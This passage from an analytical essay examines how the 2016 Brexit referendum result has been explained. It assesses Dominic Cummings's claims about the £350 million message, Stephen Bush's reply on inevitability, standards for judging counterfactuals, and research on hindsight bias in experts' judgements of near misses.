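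Cummings's consistency does not make him right about the message. His own research found that the £350 million argument was the most effective one with the fifth of voters who wanted to leave but worried about the economy, and with almost every other group. Even among UKIP voters, it did about as well as immigration. This is evidence of which argument people preferred in market research, not of how many changed their vote. To have been decisive, the message must have won over 634,751 more Remain voters than whatever Vote Leave would have said instead. Cummings compares it with talk of trade and "Go Global", a slogan he considered hopeless. Its advantage would be smaller over a campaign on immigration and border control, which his own figures suggest was also a strong message.

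He also cites the closeness of the result, but that supports the NHS message no more than it supports anything else that might have moved 1.4 per cent of the electorate.

The timing also fits Cummings's account. Leave's leading politicians took up the message on television five weeks before the vote, and he says all the polls then moved significantly towards Leave, though some of that movement reversed at the end. His private polls showed an 11-point rise in the share of people who strongly wanted to leave. But the polls cannot separate the effect of the message from other influences at the time. Vote Leave was also warning voters about Turkey joining the EU, official immigration figures came out on 26 May, and for about ten days Boris Johnson and Michael Gove, Leave's best-known Conservatives, dominated the news as a kind of alternative government.

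Finally, Cummings cites Andrew Cooper, the Remain campaign's director of strategy, who said after the vote that the power of the £350 million claim "can't be overstated". Praise from an opponent usually deserves some weight, because people are reluctant to give it. But Cooper had a defeat to explain, and losing to an irresistible slogan is easier to admit than losing through one's own mistakes. Cummings recognises this motive in others on the Remain side. When they blame lies, a populist tide or the Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn's failure to help, he dismisses their explanations as more comfortable than admitting error. He may be right about all of them, but he believes the losers when they credit his message and suspects their motives when they credit something else, which is typical of confirmation bias.

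He is also very confident about things that nobody can check. He says Cameron would have had a better than 95 per cent chance of winning if the Remain campaign had been as effective as Vote Leave's. Yet in the same essay he argues that real expertise requires an environment regular enough to predict and feedback good enough to learn from, and that politics lacks both.

Other parts of his evidence are better. He wrote about the EU and the political centre ground in 2014, and points to that article to show that he did not invent his argument after winning. He also suspects that big mistakes lose campaigns more often than excellent moves win them. That would shift some credit from his slogan to Cameron's errors, so he was not simply flattering himself by suggesting it.

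### Checks on a favoured explanation

Cummings's remedy for other people's punditry would also work on his own. He wants political programmes to make their guests give precise numerical predictions and say in advance what result would make them admit an error. The programme could then show each guest's record on screen at their next appearance.

Masket's experience shows why this helps. In the summer of 2015 he told a Canadian reporter that Trump would not win the nomination or the presidency. The statement was so definite that he could not later reinterpret it as a warning. Trump's nomination went against most leading theories and much of Masket's own work, and he had to ask whether 2016 was a fluke or the theories were wrong.

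Someone who explains a past vote can test the explanation by writing down, before looking at the data, what would count against it. If the £350 million message won the referendum, surveys that interviewed people before and after the campaign should show that those who heard and believed it moved towards Leave more than similar people who did not. Vote Leave sent out about 125 million leaflets and nearly a billion targeted digital adverts. If its records show who received which message, an analyst could compare those people's votes or later opinions. A difference close to zero would count against Cummings's explanation, and he could say now how small a difference would change his mind.

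The analyst should also look for places and years in which the factor was present and the result was not. Glasgow lost much of its heavy industry and has some of the poorest districts in Britain, but voted about two to one for Remain. This counts against Marr's statement that in such circumstances "any referendum narrows down to a single question". Being left behind may still have had an effect, because Glasgow differed in other ways too, including having a Scottish government that campaigned for Remain. Cases where the result occurred without the factor are just as useful. South East England is one of the richest regions of the country, and it voted narrowly for Leave.

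The same check weakens the Democrats' explanations. If voters rejected Mondale in 1984 because his party cared too much about minorities, they should have rejected its other candidates too. But on the same day they left the Democrats with a large majority in the House. The party still had that reputation in 2008 and 2012, when Obama won.

Counter-examples can be picked as selectively as examples, so a critic of Marr's account will think of Glasgow and a supporter will think of Sunderland. A fair check uses all 382 counting areas, or another set chosen before looking at how they voted. The check also has to match the claim. A place where the factor was present but the result did not occur shows that the factor was not enough by itself. Whether the national result would have been different without the factor depends on how many votes it moved.

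Anderson, Lepper and Ross's study suggests also trying to explain the opposite finding. Both groups of students produced sensible reasons, so sounding sensible was not evidence that a reason was right. An analyst might write that late deciders went for Trump because undecided voters want change. The analyst could as easily write that undecided voters get nervous and choose the safer option, as many people expected them to do in the referendum. If both explanations are easy to write, the analyst needs figures on what undecided voters have done in other elections.

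Finally, the analyst can ask who gains if people believe the explanation, though the answer cannot show that it is false. The county chairs who blamed the economy for Harris's defeat were choosing a cause that neither she nor they controlled, but economic conditions do affect elections, and the chairs may have been right. When someone has a motive for an explanation, there is reason to ask for evidence from a person who does not share that motive. Scholars have motives too. Masket notes that political scientists tend to credit the economy and other fundamentals, while consultants credit their own strategies and advertisements. He thinks the two groups disagree less than their arguments suggest, since consultants know that most voters will ignore them, and the dispute is about how many will pay attention.

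## Judging whether another result was possible

Cummings and his critics could agree on every vote total and every cause and still disagree about whether Remain could have won. Cummings thinks it easily could have. Some commentators reply that large forces had already made the result inevitable. The journalist Stephen Bush argues more carefully that the people involved were never going to choose differently, so no other result was possible.

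### Cummings's branching histories

Cummings originally called his essay *Branching histories of the 2016 referendum*, according to *Brexit in the Multiverse* (2017), a friend's blog post recommending it. A branching history is a course that events would have taken if some decision or accident had gone differently. Cummings says Remain would have won if about 600,000 people had decided differently (the exact figure is 634,751), and he thinks a single decision could have moved that many votes.

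Well-known politicians made some of these decisions. Cummings thinks that if Michael Gove, the minister he used to work for, had stayed out, Vote Leave would almost certainly have collapsed or had to campaign on a losing message about global trade. He criticises Cameron and Osborne for not trying harder to get Gove to issue a statement and then carry on with his day job. Without Boris Johnson, Nigel Farage would probably have been the most prominent Leave campaigner on television in the final weeks, which Cummings thinks would have lost Leave more than 600,000 middle-class votes. He also thinks Vote Leave would soon have fallen apart if Cameron had rejected the membership terms other EU governments offered in February 2016.

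Other examples involve people few voters had heard of. Cummings doubts that Vote Leave could have built its organisation without its manager, Victoria Woodcock. On 25 January 2016 a group that included some of Vote Leave's board tried to take over the campaign. The Conservative MP Steve Baker often disagreed with Cummings but did not join them, and Cummings thinks the attempt might have succeeded if he had.

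By contrast, Cummings thinks campaigning could not have changed the winner in 1984 or 2001, and the figures support this distinction. About nine in every hundred voters would have had to switch sides to reverse Reagan's popular-vote lead in 1984, compared with about two in every hundred in the referendum.

He is less convincing when he says that Leave needed many improbable or 50-50 events to go its way, and that the combination was therefore very improbable. If five independent events each have a 50 per cent chance, the chance that all five happen is about 3 per cent, far below the 25 per cent that forecasters gave Leave. But the 3 per cent is the chance of one exact route to victory. Any exact sequence of ten coin tosses has a chance of about one in a thousand, yet the chance of at least six heads is 38 per cent, because many different sequences contain six or more.

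Leave could also have won in other ways. Cummings lists many of Vote Leave's misfortunes, including constant infighting, four crucial posts held by the wrong people, and MPs who would not give up their skiing holidays. Nearly all his alternative histories remove something that helped Leave and keep the misfortunes. An analyst who instead removed the misfortunes could describe just as many histories in which Leave won by more.

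### Bush's reply

Bush (2019) wrote *What Dominic Cummings gets wrong about history* soon after Johnson became prime minister and made Cummings his chief strategist. He accepts that it is useful to think about several possible futures, but doubts that the same is true of several possible pasts. He argues that people's choices follow from their personalities, their motives and how they read their situation. On this view, Osborne chose not to raise public spending in his budgets before the referendum because of his political style and his view of the campaign, and James Comey wrote to Congress about Clinton's emails because of who he was and the pressures he saw on an FBI director. Bush allows that a subatomic particle might decay differently in another universe, but he thinks that Conservative MPs would still choose Johnson as their leader there.

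That last example came from one of Bush's own mistakes. Many MPs had told journalists privately that Johnson's record as foreign secretary convinced them he must never be prime minister, and Bush concluded that Johnson's career in front-line politics was over. He says he could write 20,000 coherent words of alternative history in which the MPs acted on their doubts, but the result would be worthless. He argues that when a forecast fails, the forecaster was missing key facts and no other outcome was possible.

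Bush refuses to blame his failed forecasts on bad luck, which is a useful discipline because forecasters who always use that excuse never have to look for what went wrong. He is also right that some of the alternatives people imagine are unrealistic. A chancellor committed to cutting welfare was not going to start spending heavily because a referendum was coming.

His argument works less well for choices that people nearly made differently. Johnson drafted a column for each side before he announced his decision in February 2016. If both columns fitted his character, his character cannot explain why he published one rather than the other, and a writer who says it does is inferring the explanation from the result. Bush says Gove's decision to abandon Johnson and run for the Conservative leadership himself was essentially impossible to predict, but still followed from Gove's thinking. Nobody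 could have tested the second claim before Gove acted.

The same person also acts differently in different circumstances. The FBI found the emails that led to Comey's letter while examining former congressman Anthony Weiner's laptop in an unrelated case. If that case had begun a month later, Comey, with the same personality and sense of duty, could have had nothing to write to Congress about until after the election.

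Bush treats the past and the future differently, which is also hard to defend. In August 2019 he wrote that it was plausible that the Conservatives would win a majority at the next election, and plausible that they would not. They won one that December. If "plausible" meant that the facts available in August did not settle the matter, that is still true of August 2019. In the same sense, a Remain win was possible on 22 June 2016, even though Leave won.

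### Determined, predictable or fragile

Cummings and Bush are partly arguing about different claims. To say that a result was *determined* is to say that, given the exact state of the world at some earlier moment, nothing else could have followed. To say that it was *predictable* is to say that people could have been confident of it using the evidence they had. To say that it was *fragile* is to say that a small change would have altered it. These claims can be true in almost any combination:

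| Result | Determined? | Predictable? | Fragile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tossed coin lands heads, in a world without chance | Yes | No | Yes |
| A committee votes five to four after all nine members have announced their choices | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| About half of a gram of radium decays in 1,600 years, each atom by chance | No | Yes | No |
| Reagan wins, judged from September 1984 | Perhaps | Yes | No |
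| Leave wins, judged from February 2016 | Perhaps | No | Probably |
| Leave wins, judged from 10 p.m. on 23 June 2016 | Yes | No | No |

The last row shows how much the claims can differ. When voting ended, nobody's decision could change the result, but bettors gave Remain a 93.5 per cent chance even though Leave had already won.

Bush's argument, if it succeeds, shows that the referendum result was determined. Cummings can accept this and still be right that nobody could have been sure of the result and that small changes would have reversed it. His view requires only that small causes sometimes have large effects, which can be true even if nothing happens by chance. Bush can accept that the result was fragile, but he would add that none of the small changes was ever going to happen.

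"Inevitable" has several meanings, and evidence that a result was inevitable in one sense doesn't show that it was inevitable in another. If the word means "determined", it applies to every event or to none in particular, and a Remain win by a single vote would have been just as inevitable as the actual result. The historian of Soviet Russia E. H. Carr similarly argued in *What Is History?* (1961) that events are inevitable only in the formal sense that a different outcome would have required different causes. He had little patience for speculation about what might have happened, but he was also happy to do without the word "inevitable".

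If "inevitable" means "predictable", the evidence is the forecasts from the time, which put Leave's chance at about one in four. The result justifies raising that estimate, but not to near certainty. Most people probably mean instead that Leave would have won anyway, a claim that has to specify a date and which changes it covers. In September 1984, for example, no likely event in the campaign could have cost Reagan the election. But in March 1981 a gunman's bullet stopped about an inch from his heart, so he could easily have died before he was re-elected, although another Republican might have won in his place.

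In *Historical Inevitability*, a lecture published in 1954, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin left open whether determinism is true, but argued that people who seriously believed it would have to give up much of their ordinary praise and blame, and that hardly anyone does. Carr disagreed, because people routinely explain why someone acted badly and still hold that person responsible. Berlin's point is a useful check on commentators about Brexit. Anyone who writes that Leave was bound to win and also that Cameron's campaign threw the referendum away should explain how both can be true.

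Carr also had a reason for leaving chance events out of history. In his example, Jones drives home drunk from a party in a car with bad brakes and kills Robinson at a blind corner. Robinson was crossing the road to buy cigarettes, and would have lived if he had not smoked. But drink, bad brakes and blind corners cause other deaths, and people can do something about them, whereas nobody would try to make roads safer by discouraging smoking. Carr thought historians should concentrate on causes that also apply to other cases.

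On this view the financial crisis resembles the drink, and Johnson's choice of column resembles the cigarettes. That is a good reason for a history of modern Britain to give the crisis more space, but it does not show that Robinson was bound to die that night. Carr could have agreed both with Cummings that the result depended on trivial things and with Marr about which causes deserve attention.

E. H. Carr suspected that people who stress the role of accident in history have usually lost. He remarked that students with poor degrees like to think examinations are a lottery. Dominic Cummings was on the winning side in 2016, so a wish to excuse defeat does not explain why he stressed chance, although he had other motives.

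### What makes a counterfactual usable

Anyone who names a cause relies on a counterfactual. When Marr says that Britain voted to leave because so many people had been left behind, he implies that it would probably have voted differently otherwise. Carr dismissed speculation about what might have been as a parlour game. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, summarises his objections: writers choose their turning points arbitrarily, guess at what would have followed and arrive at the conclusions they wanted. These are fair complaints about many alternative histories. But Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, points out that Carr relied on a counterfactual himself when he wrote that Stalin had hijacked the Russian Revolution, which implies that socialism would have developed differently without Stalin.

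So analysts need a way to tell good counterfactuals from bad ones. Tetlock and another political scientist, Aaron Belkin, proposed a set of standards in 1996, which Levy has revised and Lebow has criticised. The most useful standards are that a counterfactual should start from a small change, set out a chain of consequences that a reader can follow, and agree with what is otherwise known.

A change is small if it could easily have happened. Levy's model case is the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914, which was more likely to fail than to succeed. For decisions, he asks how close the person came to choosing differently and why they did not. If leaders passed over an option because a message got lost or because they were erratic, imagining the other choice is a small change. If they rejected it because they thought it would cost too much or damage them politically, the change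 is not small, because the analyst would also have to change their reasons. This rule settles part of the disagreement between Bush and Cummings. Higher spending by Osborne is not a small change, as Bush argues, but a different decision by Johnson is.

The chain of consequences should be short, because each link can fail. Lebow imagines that Mozart lives to 65 and invents a new musical style, which holds back Romanticism and then nationalism, so that neither world war happens. If each of five links has a 50 per cent chance, the whole chain has a chance of about 3 per cent. At 80 per cent for each link, it has a chance of about 33 per cent.

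An imagined alternative must fit the known facts of the time, and its assumptions must not contradict one another. Suppose that Richard Nixon had won the 1960 presidential election, which he lost very narrowly. He was more hawkish than John F. Kennedy, so he might have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. But Lebow points out that a more hawkish president would probably also have sent American forces to support the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If that had overthrown Fidel Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in, and so no missile crisis for Nixon to respond to.

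Levy adds that events can return to their old course after a small change. People have argued that a Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 led the United States to escalate the Vietnam War. But McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon have come along. Frank Harvey, a political scientist, concluded that Al Gore would probably have invaded Iraq too if he had won the close presidential election of 2000.

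Lebow thinks Tetlock and Belkin ask too much when they want counterfactuals to rest on well-established theories. He says that the study of world politics has none, and that the most believable small changes, such as illnesses and undelivered messages, lie outside any theory of politics. He would rather use counterfactuals to open people's minds than to test explanations. Levy compromises by accepting other good evidence, such as documents showing what leaders intended to do. Elections are easier to judge than wars in one respect, because analysts know exactly how many votes had to change. They still have to estimate how many votes would have changed without a particular person.

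### Johnson's decision and Bismarck's assassin

Johnson's decision is one of Cummings's better examples. It requires only a small change, since Johnson had a column ready for each side, and the chain of events that follows is short, covering only four months. Without Johnson, Vote Leave would lose its main means of persuading the BBC to keep Farage off the screen, Farage would become the face of the campaign, and middle-class voters who dislike him would abandon Leave. Cummings supports the last step with Vote Leave's market research, in which voters who wanted to leave the EU said they did not want to vote for Farage and were "not like that".

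The evidence is weakest on the number of votes. To reverse the result, about one in every 27 Leave voters would have had to switch to Remain, or one in 14 to stay at home. Cummings gives no calculation for his figure of more than 600,000, and it rests on his word alone. He had also spent months fighting Farage's allies for control of the campaign, which gave him a reason to judge Farage's effect on voters harshly. ITV put Farage on television despite Vote Leave's efforts, so some of the damage happened in the real campaign. A more prominent Farage might also have brought out supporters who otherwise stayed at home. And Vote Leave still had Gove and the Labour MP Gisela Stuart, who might have filled some of the gap.

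Remain might well have won if Johnson had backed it, but it is not certain that it would have. The claim about Gove is a little weaker, because Johnson might not have backed Leave without him. They announced their decisions within a day of each other, and Gove's may have helped to persuade Johnson. If it did, Gove's choice mattered more than Cummings says, but its consequences are harder to trace.

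Cummings's most ambitious example is the attempt to assassinate Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian prime minister, in May 1866. Ferdinand Cohen-Blind fired five shots at Bismarck, who survived and went on to unify Germany. Cummings writes that if Cohen-Blind had aimed very slightly differently, Germany would certainly have taken another course. He thinks it "quite plausible" that Germany would never have had a single army, that the First World War would not have happened, and that neither Lenin nor Hitler would have come to power.

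Imagining that an assassin had killed Bismarck requires only a very small change to events, since whether an assassin hits or misses is largely luck. Levy cites work by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken that uses this fact to compare successful attempts on leaders' lives with failed ones. They found that the successful ones affected the likelihood of war and of changes in a country's institutions, so the claim that Bismarck's death would have mattered is well supported.

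The rest of the chain runs for more than half a century, and each link could fail. Prussia already had its General Staff and a strong army, and many Germans wanted a single state, so another leader might have unified Germany later. Without a unified Germany, the great powers could still have gone to war over something else. Even specialists who study only the summer of 1914 reach opposite conclusions. Lebow thinks the First World War would almost certainly not have happened without the assassination of Franz Ferdinand, while the historian Paul Schroeder thinks avoiding it would have required too many difficult changes.

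Lebow suggests stating whether a counterfactual should produce one particular world, any of a group of similar worlds, or simply a world different from ours. Cummings's example is strong if he means only that the twentieth century would have been different, but weaker if he means that there would have been no world wars, because many of those different centuries would also have had terrible wars. He can reasonably call Hitler's disappearance "quite plausible", because Hitler's career depended on so many particular events that almost any large change could have prevented it.

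Schroeder's method is also useful for elections. He starts with the other result and asks what would have been necessary to produce it, rather than making one change and following its effects. Mondale would have needed something like a recession or a disaster to beat Reagan, while Remain could have won with any one of several modest changes, or a few small ones together. This also makes it harder to pick one favourite turning point and ignore the others.

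### How experts treat near misses

People who judge whether another result was possible have theories of their own to protect. The experts Tetlock studied in 1998 accepted near misses that excused their failed forecasts, a defence he called "I was almost right". They rejected near misses that threatened their view of the past, which he called "I was not almost wrong". Both tendencies were stronger among people who liked simple explanations and settled answers.

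These defences appear on both sides of the argument over the referendum. Commentators who had explained the result by one large force had a reason to deny that Johnson's choice mattered, as Cummings complains. A forecaster who had given Remain a 90 per cent chance had a reason to dwell on the 634,751 votes, an excuse that Bush refuses.

Experts who say a failed forecast nearly came true are sometimes correct. In 1995 Quebec voted against becoming a sovereign country by 50.6 per cent to 49.4, so anyone who had forecast the opposite was almost right. The fair test is whether experts apply the same standard when a near miss counts against them. Someone who defends a forecast about Quebec this way should accept that Remain nearly won in 2016, because the swing needed to reverse that result was also small, at 1.9 points compared with 0.6 in Quebec.

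In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2017; first published in 2001) confirmed that experts who are strongly committed to a general theory and prefer settled explanations are more likely to reject the idea that an outcome they can explain might easily have been different. They then tried to change experts' minds. In one experiment, which Lebow describes, foreign policy experts were asked at what point in the Cuban missile crisis some kind of peaceful ending became inevitable, and at what point all the more violent endings became impossible.

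The question about peace and the question about violent endings should have the same answer, because peace is certain exactly when every violent ending has been ruled out. But the experts saw substantially more room for a different outcome when asked about the violent endings. A commentator who asks when Leave's victory became certain may therefore choose an earlier date than one who asks when Remain's last chance disappeared.

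Tetlock and Lebow report that many experts surprised themselves when they worked through particular what-if scenarios, so their theories did not completely control their judgements. But the more effort they spent on alternative histories, the more likely they were to give too much probability to too many of them.

Suppose, for example, that an analyst looking back from 2017 gives Leave and Remain each a 50 per cent chance as of the start of 2016. A colleague then asks about four separate ways Remain could have won: by a landslide, comfortably, narrowly, or by a few thousand votes after a recount. The analyst thinks about each, pictures it vividly, and gives them 10, 20, 25 and 10 per cent. Remain's chances now add up to 65 per cent, and adding Leave's 50 makes 115.

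Scaling the figures down to total 100 makes them consistent, but Leave ends up with 43 per cent only because the colleague asked for details about one side. If the colleague had split up the Leave wins instead, Leave's share would probably have risen. It is better to split both sides equally finely. In the referendum, this means also imagining that the January takeover never happened, that Conservative MPs campaigned at weekends and that Leave won by eight points.

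How vividly someone can picture an alternative depends partly on what they know, and is a poor measure of how likely it was. Cummings is especially prone to confusing the two because he knew the campaign from the inside. He writes that some branches of history in which Leave lost "still seem almost real to me". Most readers have never heard of Victoria Woodcock, and will find it hard to imagine how the referendum would have gone without her.

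### Considering the opposite

Psychologists have tested a simpler exercise than writing alternative histories, in which people think of reasons why something else might have been true. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with firm opinions on the death penalty some studies that supported their side and some that opposed it. Telling the students to be fair and unbiased did little to stop them from favouring the studies they agreed with. They showed less of this bias when told to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

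A reader persuaded by a county-level study linking lost factory jobs to Trump's vote in 2016 can imagine that the same method had found no link, and ask whether the method's weaknesses would then have seemed more serious.

Considering the opposite also reduces hindsight bias. In 1988, Hal Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case history and told some of them which of several diagnoses was correct. Those who were told had to estimate how probable they would have thought each diagnosis without knowing the answer. The bias was smaller among those who first wrote down one reason why each diagnosis might have been right. Writing one reason for each possibility takes a few minutes and treats them all alike.

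Asking people for more alternative outcomes can increase hindsight bias, because they treat the difficulty of thinking of alternatives as evidence that the actual outcome was more likely. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker reported in 2002 that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently showed more hindsight bias than people who had to list two. People also showed more bias when they furrowed their brows while listing alternatives, which made the task feel harder. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because another researcher, Uri Simonsohn, questioned the data in some of Sanna's other papers, after which Sanna left the University of Michigan in 2012.

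If the finding holds, imagining alternatives leads experts who invent them easily to believe in too many, and leads people who struggle to find any to decide that the result was bound to happen. An analyst can guard against both errors by choosing two or three alternatives, including at least one that favours the winning side, and writing out each chain of consequences with a rough probability for every link. Colleagues who remember the campaign differently can then dispute a particular number, such as the share of Leave voters who would have deserted Farage.
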